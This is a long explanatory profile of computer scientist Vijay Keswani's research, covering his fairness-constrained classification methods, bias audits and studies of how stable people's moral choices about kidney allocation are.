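# Vijay Keswani's career and research, from algorithmic fairness to moral judgment in AI

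## Keswani's career and the ideas behind his research

Vijay Keswani is a computer scientist and an assistant professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi. He studies automated decisions about people, such as which loan applicant to approve or which patient should get a donated kidney. Most of his work, nearly all of it with coauthors, concerns how to build the values of a person or a community into such decisions. While at Duke University, he gave a seminar at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore titled *How Can We Involve People in AI Decision-Making?*, a question that fits most of his publications. Some of his work is purely technical, such as a 2022 optimization algorithm with Oren Mangoubi, Sushant Sachdeva and Nisheeth Vishnoi.

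As a doctoral student, first in Switzerland and then at Yale, Keswani worked mainly on algorithmic fairness. In that field, a designer chooses a value in advance, such as similar approval rates for men and women, and the hard part is getting a system that learns from data to satisfy it. Since 2023 he has worked on the earlier step of finding out what people value and whether a questionnaire and a formula can capture it.

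### From Kanpur to Yale

According to his curriculum vitae, Keswani studied at IIT Kanpur from 2011 to 2016, earning bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science and engineering. He wrote his master's thesis with Rajat Mittal on Laplacian solvers, which are fast methods for solving the equations that describe networks. He then spent a year as a product engineer at the software company Sprinklr in Gurgaon.

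Keswani began a doctorate in computer science at EPFL in Lausanne, Switzerland, in 2017 and moved to Yale's Department of Statistics and Data Science in 2019. On his homepage, he names L. Elisa Celis as his adviser. Vishnoi co-authored six of the papers on Keswani's curriculum vitae. The earliest of these date from Keswani's time at EPFL and include one with Sayash Kapoor, Vishnoi and Celis that describes a prototype news search that mixes liberal and conservative articles. By 2019 the group had turned to fair classification, which occupied much of Keswani's doctorate.

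Keswani was a research intern at Amazon's cloud AI division in Palo Alto in 2020 and again in 2021. Outside his department at Yale, he was also a policy fellow at the Institution for Social and Policy Studies in 2022 and a resident fellow at the Law School's Information Society Project in 2022-2023. He draws on law in a working paper with Celis that evaluates fair classifiers by anti-subordination, the legal principle that rules should not keep a disadvantaged group in a subordinate position.

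He received his doctorate in 2023 for a dissertation titled "Algorithmic Decision-Making with Stakeholder Participation". It is about how to make decision systems trustworthy by involving people, either as users whose feedback the system uses or as experts who share the work. His papers from those years include both approaches. With Matthew Lease and Krishnaram Kenthapadi he designed a system that hands a case to a human expert when its confidence is low. With Florian Evéquoz, Johan Rochel and Celis he worked on a primary election in the Swiss canton of Valais. Voters stated what kinds of representation the winning group should provide, and a program then picked popular candidates who together met those wishes. Of his early work, the election is closest to his later research, because the voters rather than the programmers set the standard.

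### The group at Duke and Carnegie Mellon

Keswani joined Duke University in 2023 as a postdoctoral associate in the Social Science Research Institute, the philosophy department and the Kenan Institute for Ethics. He worked with Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Jana Schaich Borg at Duke, and with Vincent Conitzer and Hoda Heidari at Carnegie Mellon University. Duke describes their shared problem as how to determine the right objective for the many algorithms that need someone to specify one.

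Three of the four had worked together well before he arrived. Bass Connections, a Duke program for research teams that include students, lists a 2017 paper on moral decision-making frameworks for AI by Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong, Schaich Borg and two others. It also lists a 2018 paper, led by Rachel Freedman, on adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to human values, so Keswani joined kidney research that was already under way.

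Sinnott-Armstrong, a professor of practical ethics, contributes the philosophical work on which considerations ought to count and when a change of mind deserves respect. Schaich Borg contributes research on how people actually judge. From 2018 to 2020 she directed a Templeton World Charity Foundation project on using AI to reduce the ignorance, confusion and partiality that distort moral judgment. Conitzer is a computer scientist who has worked on turning such judgments into algorithms. The three have written a book on moral AI, according to a Heise report on the Duke research. Heidari's specialty is participation in machine learning. In 2023 she published a critical survey of the subject with Michael Feffer, Michael Skirpan and Zachary Lipton, and a paper with Feffer and Lipton on the problems with merging many people's moral preferences into one.

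Three papers from 2025 present much of the group's work. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty people about who should get a kidney. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people to make such choices over several sessions, to see whether their answers changed. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) proposed a new kind of model of how people make these choices. Cyrus Cousins, its lead author, was also at Duke.

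In all three papers, the Duke authors thank OpenAI and Duke for financial support. In the two later papers, Heidari acknowledges separate funding from the National Science Foundation and from a research center that Carnegie Mellon runs with the US standards agency NIST. The acknowledgments do not identify a particular OpenAI grant. Duke lists one, *Making Moral AI*, which ran from July 1, 2022 to June 30, 2026. eWeek reported that it was worth $1 million and named Sinnott-Armstrong as principal investigator and Schaich Borg as co-investigator, so it is probably the source. Sinnott-Armstrong also discloses in *Moral Change or Noise?* that he founded and owns a company named Patient Preference Predictors. These interests are relevant to research on predicting preferences, though the group's findings are mostly critical of the standard methods.

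Keswani has since moved to IIT Delhi, where the computer science department lists him as an assistant professor. The listing was posted on December 29, 2025 and updated on January 16, 2026, but it doesn't include his start date. He was teaching there by January 2026, when his course *Responsible AI* began. An older copy of his homepage and *Moral Change or Noise?* still list him at Duke, while the revised version of his paper with Cousins lists him at IIT Delhi.

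### Classifiers, preferences and alignment

A classifier is a rule, usually learned from data, that sorts cases into categories such as "approve" and "reject". A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or gender, that researchers use to compare how a classifier treats different groups. For example, if gender is the protected attribute and a lender's classifier approves 60 of every 100 men who apply and 45 of every 100 women, the gap in approval rates is 15 percentage points.

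The data alone cannot settle whether the lender ought to close that gap. If men and women with the same income and debts get the same answer, and the gap comes entirely from differences in income, the lender may see nothing to correct unless they think the income difference is itself unjust. In 2019 Celis, Lingxiao Huang, Keswani and Vishnoi published a method for training fair classifiers that takes the fairness measure as an input, so someone still has to choose the measure.

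Preference elicitation means asking people questions to learn what they value or would choose. In their interview paper, Keswani and colleagues describe how this is usually done for moral questions. Researchers ask a person to decide what to do in a series of invented situations, then fit a model that predicts what that person would decide in new ones. This model may be enough for an AI that assists only that person, but for an AI that serves a hospital or a city, researchers must also combine the preferences of many people.

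The best-known example is the Moral Machine experiment, in which Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people whether an autonomous vehicle should harm its passengers or pedestrians. Other researchers have used similar methods to allocate donated food and prioritize patients. Researchers who use these methods usually assume that a person has stable preferences and that a fairly simple formula can express them. Much of Keswani's work since 2023 tests one or the other of these assumptions.

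AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on the preferences of their users or of society, and within limits that those preferences set. Keswani and colleagues point out in *Moral Change or Noise?* that people have described both biased behavior and threats to human existence as failures of alignment. The group's own experiments use a much narrower definition, measuring alignment by how well a model predicts a person's choices. The interview paper adds the stricter requirement that the model should also reach a choice in the way the person does.

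### Choosing who gets the kidney

In a pairwise comparison, a person chooses between two options. In the Duke and Carnegie Mellon work, the options are two hypothetical patients, A and B, who both need a kidney when only one is available. The participant reads a short profile of each patient and picks one.

In the large survey, Keswani and colleagues described every patient by eight features:

- number of dependent children
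- years of life the transplant would add
- alcoholic drinks per day before the diagnosis
- number of past violent crimes
- level of obesity
- hours per week the patient could work after the transplant
- years on the waiting list
- chance that the patient's immune system rejects the kidney

The interviews used close versions of six of these, leaving out drinking and the risk of rejection. The mix of medical and social facts was deliberate. Clinicians, policymakers and the public all tend to favor years gained and years waited, whereas dependents and criminal record matter to many laypeople but have little to do with medicine. Working hours served partly as a check, because people in earlier studies had given them almost no weight. A similar result in the interviews would suggest that the new participants judged in much the same way.

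Kidney allocation suits this research for several reasons. Kidneys are scarce, and software already helps match donors with patients. In the United States, a national network keeps the registry and writes the rules, which aim to get the most benefit from transplants while reducing racial and economic disparities. As Cousins and colleagues note, a model of who deserves a kidney also has no ground truth. It can't be tested the way a model of house prices can be checked against sales, so the people it represents have to be able to examine its reasoning.

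The task still differs greatly from real transplant decisions, because the participants were members of the public and the patients were hypothetical. Keswani and colleagues caution that medical professionals might decide differently. To make the task feel more serious in the interviews, the researchers explained what life on dialysis involves and asked participants to imagine sitting on a hospital committee writing new allocation rules. The answers are therefore better evidence of what people think the policy should be than of what they would do under pressure.

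The design has spread beyond the group. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave the same kind of dilemma to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to compare their choices with people's. John Dickerson also co-authored the 2018 kidney exchange paper.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

To get from a pile of choices to a model, researchers need a rule that links what a person values to what that person picks. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each option a score, S, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability of choice:

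P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S(A) − S(B))))

Here exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give A a one-half probability of being chosen. If A leads by 1 point, the probability is about 73%, and if A leads by 3 points, it is about 95%. As the lead grows, the probability approaches 1 but never reaches it. Equivalently, the logarithm of the odds, P(A chosen) divided by P(B chosen), equals S(A) − S(B).

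The simplest scoring method in the kidney studies multiplies each feature of a patient by a weight and adds up the results, with a separate set of weights for every participant. In one sample comparison from the interview paper, Patient A has three dependents and has waited one year, while Patient B has no dependents and has waited seven years. They are otherwise alike, so the other features cancel out when their scores are compared.

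Suppose a participant gives a weight of 0.5 to each dependent and 0.2 to each year of waiting (these weights are invented). Patient A scores 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.7, and patient B scores 7 × 0.2 = 1.4. The formula converts the difference of 0.3 into a 57% chance of choosing A. If a second participant gives each year of waiting twice the weight, the scores are 1.9 and 2.8, and the chance of choosing A falls to 29%.

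In practice, the researchers know the participant's choices and need to estimate the weights. They use logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that make those choices most probable. Chatbot developers often use the same formula to convert people's judgments on pairs of replies into a score, which they then train the chatbot to raise.

The weighted sum assumes that three dependents against none should sway a person exactly as much as five against two, and that the seventh year of waiting counts as much as the first. Someone who cares only whether a patient has any dependents does not judge this way. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only a score for each patient, and that score does not have to be a weighted sum. Cousins and colleagues therefore keep the formula for comparing patients but replace the fixed weights with rules learned separately for each feature.

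## Methods for fair classification and debiasing

Keswani's best-known technical work from his doctorate is a set of three methods for making classifiers treat groups more equally. He developed all three with Celis and Vishnoi, and they worked with Huang on two of them. The papers appeared at conferences in 2019, 2020 and 2021. They belong to an earlier period of machine learning, and their experiments use small tables of records and simple classifiers such as decision trees and logistic regression.

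All three rely on fairness constraints, which limit how far a classifier's results may differ between groups. The simplest kind uses selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its members that the classifier selects, for example for a loan or a job. Dividing the lowest rate by the highest gives the selection ratio, which is 1 when the rates are equal. A rule in US labor law sets the minimum ratio at 0.8.

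### Training under a constraint

Researchers used to design a separate algorithm for each definition of fairness. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, offered a single algorithm that takes the definition as an input. The user supplies past cases with known outcomes, a measure of how each group fares, and a minimum ratio τ between the worst-off and best-off groups. The algorithm looks for the classifier f that makes the fewest errors while meeting that minimum:

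minimize P(f ≠ Y) subject to min q_i(f) / max q_i(f) ≥ τ

Here Y is the true outcome and q_i(f) is the measure for group i, such as the selection rate or the false discovery rate. In lending, the false discovery rate is the share of approved borrowers who default. It is harder to constrain than the selection rate because approving different people changes both the number of defaults and the number of loans. An earlier team had left this as an open problem, and Celis and colleagues believed their method was the first to handle it with a provable guarantee.

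When a constraint limits a ratio, standard optimization software can get stuck on an answer that is better only than the answers close to it. The team therefore replaced the ratio limit with a series of fixed ranges. A τ of 0.8 and a step size of 0.01 give 80 ranges. The fortieth, for example, requires every group's selection rate to lie between 39% and 50%. The algorithm solves the easier problem for each range and keeps the most accurate classifier it finds.

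Within each range, the best classifier is an ordinary one with a shifted cutoff. Without constraints, the most accurate rule selects anyone whose chance of a good outcome exceeds 50%. With a constraint on selection rates, it selects a person with record x if

P(Y = 1 | x) − 0.5 + Σ λ_i · P(group i | x) / P(group i) > 0

where λ_i is a bonus or penalty that the algorithm computes for group i. Suppose there are as many men as women, and the λ values are 0.05 for women and −0.05 for men (both invented). An applicant whose record is 80% likely to be a woman's gets a correction of 0.06, and so needs a 44% chance of repaying instead of 50%. This version of the rule doesn't use the applicant's recorded gender, but it does use a guess at it from the rest of the record.

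The algorithm must estimate all these probabilities from a sample, so its guarantees depend on the accuracy of the estimates. The classifier's error rate is at most that of the best classifier under a slightly stricter fairness constraint, plus twice the distance between the estimated and true distributions. Its fairness can fall below the required level by at most the step size plus the error in estimating the group measures.

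The main test was predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year in Adult, a dataset of 45,222 people. Without a constraint, the selection ratio between women and men was 0.33 and accuracy was 83%. Adding one raised the ratio to an average of 0.89 and lowered accuracy to 77%. When the team constrained selection rates and false discovery rates together, accuracy fell to 44%. The method also performed poorly on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants compiled by the news organization ProPublica. There the ratio of false discovery rates between Black and white defendants peaked at about 0.80, while a rival method reached 0.98. The team attributed this to the simple bell-curve model they used to estimate the probabilities.

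### Repairing the data

Another option is to correct the data before training an ordinary classifier on it. *Data preprocessing to mitigate bias* (Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi, 2019) presents a method for turning a dataset into a synthetic one in which the groups are about equally large and about equally likely to have the good outcome. The user chooses how close to equal they should be.

The method begins by weighting the records. Each record's weight is the number of people with that outcome divided by the number in the same group with that outcome. For example, if 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women got a loan, a man with a loan gets a weight of 90/60 = 1.5, and a woman with a loan gets 90/30 = 3. Each group's loans then have a total weight of 90 and its refusals 110, so both groups have a weighted loan rate of 45%.

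Weights alone can only repeat people who are already in the data. The method therefore mixes the weighted records with a uniform distribution, in which every possible combination of attributes is equally likely. In the experiments the mix was half and half. The algorithm then looks for the distribution p that stays as close as possible to this mixture q while matching averages that the user chooses, such as 50% women. This is the maximum entropy approach of the title, and its solution always has the same form:

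p(x) ∝ q(x) · exp(λ · x)

The method is practical because the vector λ holds only one number per column of the table. A table with 40 yes-or-no columns has about a trillion possible records, but the algorithm has to find only 40 numbers. It also avoids summing over every possible record, because the uniform part of the sum splits into one small sum per column and the weighted part covers only the records in the dataset.

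If the user sets the target ratio at τ, the theorem guarantees a ratio of good outcomes of at least τ − 4δ(1 + τ)/(C + 4δ), where C is the uniform distribution's share of the mixture and δ measures how far the final distribution moved from the mixture. The bound can be weak. For gender in a small version of the COMPAS dataset, the bound was 0.85 and the measured ratio was 0.98. For the Adult dataset, the bound was 0.23 and the measured ratio was 0.97.

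The experiments were more encouraging than the theorem. In the raw Adult data there were 0.49 women for every man, and women were 0.36 times as likely as men to have a high income. Both ratios were at least 0.97 in the synthetic data. Decision trees trained on the raw data had a selection ratio of 0.36 and an accuracy of 80%, compared with 0.95 and 77% for trees trained on one version of the synthetic data. A simpler weighting method reached 0.85 and 78% but did not correct the shortage of women. On a larger version of COMPAS, with about 140 billion possible records, the new method took 40 seconds, while a rival optimization method could not run.

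### When group labels are wrong

Both methods assume that the data correctly record who belongs to which group. But people misreport, clerks make mistakes, and some lenders have to guess race from surnames and addresses. In *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, Celis, Huang and colleagues (2020) worked out how to impose a fairness constraint when some of the group labels are wrong.

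Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. The classifier selects 60% of A and 30% of B, so the ratio of selection rates is 0.50. Suppose also that a random 20% of the people in each group have the wrong group label. The 500 people labeled A are then 400 members of A, of whom the classifier selects 240, and 100 members of B, of whom it selects 30, for a selection rate of 54%. Among the 500 people labeled B, it selects 180, or 36%. The measured ratio is 0.67, so a regulator who requires at least 0.60 would approve a classifier whose true ratio is 0.50.

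The correction works backward from the flip rate. To recover group A's selection rate, it takes 80% of the A-label count and subtracts 20% of the B-label count, for selected people and for everyone:

(0.8 × 270 − 0.2 × 180) / (0.8 × 500 − 0.2 × 500) = 180 / 300 = 60%

The subtraction removes the members of B from the count. It also multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by 0.6, which cancels. The same calculation for group B gives (0.8 × 180 − 0.2 × 270) / 300 = 30%. The ratio is again 0.50, and the classifier fails the test, as it should. With more than two groups, the calculation uses the inverse of a matrix of flip rates.

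Celis and colleagues train a classifier to minimize loss, a measure of its errors, while keeping this corrected ratio at or above τ − δ, where δ is a small slack. The user can also require each group's selected members to make up a minimum share of the data, because the correction is unreliable when a group has very few of them. The algorithm is guaranteed, with high probability, to return a classifier whose loss is no higher than that of the best truly fair classifier and whose true ratio is at least τ − 3δ.

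That probability depends on the amount of data. With the example's flip rates, a minimum share of 10% and a slack of 0.05, the bound is informative only above about 60 billion records, even for the simplest family of classifiers. The paper's versions of Adult and COMPAS have 48,842 and 6,172 records, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof for datasets of ordinary size.

In the Adult experiments, the team flipped 30% of women's labels and 10% of men's. Without a constraint, the selection ratio was 0.31. A constraint on the uncorrected labels raised it to 0.68 on average, and the corrected constraint raised it to 0.85, both with 76% accuracy. The standard errors were large, at 0.24 and 0.15, so the corrected constraint is likely but not certain to be better on this dataset.

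The method also depends on knowing the flip rates. If the regulator in the example believed that only 10% of labels were wrong, the corrected rates would be 56.25% and 33.75%, a ratio of exactly 0.60, and the classifier would pass. Errors that depend on other facts about a person also pose a difficulty. For example, guesses from surnames and addresses are likely to be wrong more often for some people than for others. The team left methods designed for such errors to future work.

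### The cost in accuracy

All three papers describe the loss of accuracy as small, at least in most cases. Their results for sex or gender on the Adult dataset are similar enough to compare, although the classifiers differ and only the last row involves wrong labels.

| Method | Selection ratio, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained training | 0.33 → 0.89 | 83% → 77% |
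| Synthetic data | 0.36 → 0.95 | 80% → 77% |
| Noise correction | 0.31 → 0.85 | 80% → 76% |

Only about 24% of the people in the Adult dataset earn more than $50,000, so a program that predicted a low income for everyone would be right 76% of the time. The constraints lowered accuracy by three to six points, which was most or all of the classifiers' advantage over such a program. The comparison is a little unfair, since the program would never select anyone.

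The loss of accuracy also varied by dataset. For race in COMPAS, the noise correction raised the selection ratio of the worst-off group from 0.66 to 0.91, but accuracy fell from 67% to 55%, barely better than predicting the same outcome for everyone. The synthetic-data method raised the ratio for race from 0.75 to 0.96 and lost only one percentage point of accuracy, but its task was easier because the labels were correct and there were two racial categories instead of three.

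### Giving people a role

None of these methods helps a designer choose a fairness measure. In the paper on wrong labels, Celis and colleagues recommend dialogue between users and designers, regular public audits and community feedback. Several of Keswani's other projects from these years gave people a role in the system itself.

In 2019, about 89 of the top 100 Google image results for "CEO" showed men. Counting them is easy for one search but laborious for thousands, because the images come without gender labels. To audit such collections, Keswani and Celis (2021), in *Auditing for Diversity using Representative Examples*, proposed labeling one small control set, with equal numbers of men and women, and reusing it for every search. Their program measures a collection's average similarity to each half of the control set and converts the difference into an estimate of the gender gap. The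 control set has to resemble the collection (full-body photographs don't work for auditing portraits), and a larger set gives a smaller error. According to Keswani's curriculum vitae, the method became a Firefox plugin called Imaginaries, which lets people check image searches themselves. In April 2025, he gave an online talk for IIT Delhi about how users and other stakeholders can help discover and correct biases in image search.

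*Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021) gives human experts a more direct role by putting them on a panel with the classifier. A program called the deferrer decides how much weight each member gets in each case. It trains together with the classifier, so the classifier can adapt to what the experts do well. In tests on offensive language, with simulated experts and with crowdworkers, the system was more accurate than a classifier alone, and versions with a fairness goal narrowed the gap between dialects. Training requires the experts' past decisions and the correct answers, so the method suits medical diagnosis better than disputes about values. Other researchers have since worked on the problem, and *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) cites the paper among several methods for deferring to more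 than one expert.

In the Valais primaries, the public chose the representation constraint. Appel Citoyen, a citizens' movement, held a primary in each of eight districts to select candidates for an assembly that would write a new cantonal constitution. Everyone could vote, including foreigners living in the canton. According to *Diverse Representation via Computational Participatory Elections* (2022), the organizers published the consequences of each possible representation rule before the vote. A program applied the chosen rules during the count, so voters did not have to balance their own ballots. Mathematically, this method is close to the fairness constraints above, with popularity in place of accuracy.

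### Limits of equal rates

Keswani's later papers with Celis contain some of the strongest criticism of fairness constraints in his work. People who know how a classifier works will try to change their records to get a better result, for example by paying down a debt before applying for a loan. Suppose a lender approves half of the men and half of the women, but the rejected men typically need to pay off another $2,000 to qualify and the rejected women another $8,000 (again, invented numbers). The selection ratio is 1, yet qualifying costs the rejected women four times as much. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (Keswani and Celis, 2022) showed that standard fairness constraints do not guarantee a smaller gap in these costs, and proposed a training method that directly lowers the cost for the minority group.

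The data may also never show who was wrongly rejected. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so a mistaken belief about a group can persist indefinitely. In *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024), Keswani, Anay Mehrotra and Celis train classifiers that deliberately select some people in order to learn their outcomes, with a focus on minority groups.

Keswani and Celis also questioned the aim itself. The selection ratio treats groups symmetrically, so a lender can satisfy it by making one group worse off. In the earlier example, cutting group A's approval rate from 60% to 30% would produce a perfect ratio without giving group B any more loans. One can object to this using the legal principle of anti-subordination, which focuses on which group is disadvantaged and whether the decision improves its position. Keswani and Celis presented an anti-subordination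 approach to classification in 2022. In a 2024 paper that Keswani lists, they use the principle to examine why designers build fair classifiers and how they apply them, and they propose guidelines for making the effects on the people concerned "equitable and progressive". A designer applying the principle has to judge who is disadvantaged and what would help them, and can't do so from selection rates alone.

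## Measuring people's moral judgments

Designers who don't want to make such judgments alone can ask other people, but learning someone's values may take dozens of questions. Many researchers shorten the process with active learning, in which a program uses earlier answers to choose the most informative next question. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested whether active learning works for moral preferences, which may be less settled than the method assumes.

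### Choosing the next question

In the earlier example, a participant gives a weight of 0.5 to each dependent and 0.2 to each year of waiting. If one patient has more dependents and has also waited longer, the choice is obvious and the program learns almost nothing from it. But if one patient has two more dependents and the other has waited five years longer, their scores are equal, and the participant's answer shows whether they value a dependent more or less than two and a half years of waiting.

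Keswani and colleagues tried two ways of finding such questions. The first estimates the boundary between comparisons where the person would choose A and those where they would choose B, then selects the comparison closest to it. The second, a Bayesian method, considers many preferences that could explain the answers so far and searches for a question for which those preferences strongly predict different answers.

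Both methods work best if the person's preferences stay the same, their answers contain little noise, and the model class includes a model close to how they decide. The team ran tests that violated each of these assumptions, using 50 simulated people per test. Each simulated person answered up to 50 questions, and the team checked how well the resulting model predicted their choices in 1,000 new comparisons.

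When preferences changed partway through, the active methods' performance depended on how many features described each patient. With five features, the Bayesian method often recovered, and even after a switch to entirely new weights, it overtook random questioning within 20 questions on average. With ten features and a change at question 20 or 30, both active methods often did no better than random questioning and sometimes did worse, because they still relied on answers that no longer applied.

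Active learning also lost most of its advantage when the simulated people followed if-then rules but the program estimated weights. The Bayesian method kept its lead when noise affected only the comparison between two scores. When the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, the lead almost disappeared unless the variation was small.

### Asking the same question again

Simulations can't show how often real people break these assumptions. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption of stable preferences in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, recruiting 30 people for one study and 82 for another. Participants made 60 choices between kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognize. The analysis covers the people who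 gave at least 300 of the 600 answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

In the larger study, nearly everyone agreed on three of the repeated comparisons, and people gave their usual answer to these at least 99% of the time. On the three that divided participants, people departed from their usual answer 12-14% of the time. The smaller study had only one comparison that clearly divided people, and they departed from their usual answer to it 10% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues give a range of 10-18% in their abstract, but the averages in their results go no higher than 14%. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed an answer, while some split their answers to a comparison evenly.

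Carelessness probably explains little of this. In the larger study, people had to confirm every choice, and on the repeated comparisons they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on one comparison. Most clearly, people changed their answers more often on close calls, where a Bradley-Terry model of their own choices gave the two patients similar scores. Active learning therefore selects the questions that people answer least reliably.

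Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible comparisons, while models of different people agreed on 73%. The gap is small, but the two figures are not quite comparable, because the models of different people used data from all their sessions. A single session has too few answers to determine a model exactly. When the team simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly, their session models agreed only 89% of the time, so 89% is a better benchmark for the 80% than 100%.

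### Asking for reasons

People's choices show that they change their answers, but don't show what they were thinking. From January to July 2024, Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public, who reasoned aloud about three comparisons. The first used features that the participant had called relevant. The other two came from Keswani's work with Boerstler, in which many people had changed their answers to those comparisons.

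Ten participants used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot express. One considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, reasoning that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. Others counted waiting time only when it reached about five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Some ignored small differences, or gave dependents more importance if the patient was young.

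Four people changed an opinion as they talked. One had dismissed working hours as irrelevant, then began to treat them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some wanted more information about the patients. The interviews show that the usual class of models leaves out rules that some people use, and that people can have reasons for changing their answers. Twenty interviews are too few to establish how common these patterns are, and the two difficult comparisons probably produced more doubt than ordinary ones would.

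The participants had mixed feelings about giving AI a role in allocating kidneys. Thirteen thought it could be useful, but 17 urged caution and human oversight. One hoped that a fairly programmed computer would spare people the guilt of deciding, while another most feared a system without empathy.

### Tracking answers across sessions

*Moral Change or Noise?* used a similar design with many more people. Keswani and colleagues recruited 1,410, of whom 1,227 passed the attention checks. The analysis covers the 404 who completed at least three of the five sessions, including 132 who completed all five. Sessions were about two days apart and took 22 minutes on average. People who keep coming back may be more careful than those who drop out, so the results could understate how often people in general change their answers.

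Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. For each one, the team calculated the participant's response stability:

RS = times the participant chose their usual patient / times the comparison appeared

Someone who completed all five sessions saw each of these comparisons ten times. If they chose patient A eight times and patient B twice, their response stability was 8/10 = 0.8 and their instability was 0.2. The team's wording beside the formula reverses its meaning by defining response stability as the fraction of answers that deviate from the usual one, which would be 0.2. Under the formula, the lowest possible stability is 0.5, but someone who tossed a coin for each answer would average about 0.62.

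Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across the six comparisons. It was lowest when seven of the eight features favored the same patient. People whose choices depended on more features gave less stable answers, as did those who took longer to respond, although the link with time was modest.

The second measure, model stability, uses all 60 answers from each session. The team fitted a model to each session and had the models predict the same 10,000 random comparisons. They then corrected for the agreement they would expect by chance:

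MS = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, their model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. As in the earlier study, some disagreement is bound to come from fitting models to so few answers. But models from sessions further apart also tended to agree less, though the correlation was weak (−0.12), and having few answers would not by itself cause that.

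The team split participants at the median of each measure, which produced four groups.

| Answers to repeated questions | Models across sessions | People | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started with fairly simple models and relied more and more on their top feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Also simplified, but from a more complex start |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
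| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and kept changing their importance |

"Stable" here only means more stable than the median participant. AI models had higher error rates when predicting the choices of people who were unstable on both measures than of people who were stable on both. The difference was 16 percentage points for a neural network trained separately on each person's answers, and 5 points for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that the team trained on pooled answers. Despite its smaller gap, GPT-2 made more errors for every group.

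For the least stable group, the neural network's predictions also got worse as participants answered more questions after it was trained, and this decline was clear in three of four tests. Some error is unavoidable with these participants. If a person chooses patient A eight times out of ten, with no pattern to the exceptions, even a perfect model will be wrong about that comparison 20% of the time.

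### Which preference to follow

When someone's answers change, an AI could follow the earlier ones, the later ones or a mixture, and the right choice depends on why they changed. Suppose a participant weighs five features in the first session and only years of life gained in the last. The first session is the better guide if they got tired and stopped reading the other features, but the last is better if 300 comparisons helped them work out what they care about. Both explanations predict the same choices, and response times may not distinguish them, since a tired person and a person with a settled rule could both answer quickly.

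Keswani and colleagues see a similar ambiguity in people who kept using many features. If those people haven't yet formed a preference, researchers should keep asking them questions. If they want to deliberate over every case, an AI could follow their current preferences while pointing out their inconsistencies. Engineers already have methods that give recent answers more weight and methods that tolerate noise, but they need to know why people's answers changed before they can choose a method.

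The team suggests collecting reasons as well as choices, though self-reports have their own problems. At the end of the fifth session, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them. The ratings matched the choices least well among people with stable answers, probably because these people relied on a few features but reported that more had mattered. The differences between groups were only borderline significant. Experiments could provide stronger evidence, and Boerstler and colleagues called for studies that manipulate possible causes of instability, such as the number of comparisons people face before a break.

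The study's short duration also limits what it can show about changing values. Participants who completed all five sessions took a little over eight days on average, which is long enough for practice or boredom to affect their answers but short for a change in moral outlook. Keswani and colleagues suggest that preferences may change more over longer periods. The study also cannot show how stable a transplant doctor's judgments would be, because its participants were laypeople answering questions about hypothetical patients.

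### Conflict behind a forced choice

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, offer another explanation for inconsistent answers besides reflection and fatigue. They argue that people may have several firm priorities that a forced choice between two options cannot express.

Sometimes those priorities conflict. A person who must choose between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers may have strong reasons on both sides and be unable to decide. If the choice is whether a trolley should hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag, the person has no strong reason either way. A Bradley-Terry model can represent both cases only by making the person about equally likely to choose either option.

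Flanigan and Si looked for signs of indecision in the transcripts of Keswani's 20 interviews, such as hedging, going back and forth, or discomfort with choosing. They found at least one sign in 18 of the transcripts, and eight people showed signs in two or more of the three comparisons. Keswani and colleagues had counted six people as unsure, but Flanigan and Si looked for a much broader set of signs. One interviewee chose a patient and then said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A dataset of choices would record that answer the same way as a confident one.

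People may also care about the overall pattern of decisions. A participant might want kidneys to go equally often to parents and to people without children. Whether a parent should get a particular kidney then depends on who gets the others, which a single comparison doesn't include. Flanigan and Si prove that for some priorities of this kind, no number of pairwise comparisons can reveal how much weight a person gives them. In one of their examples, a person cares mostly about equal shares and a little about family. The fitted model captures only the preference for family, so it recommends giving everything to relatives.

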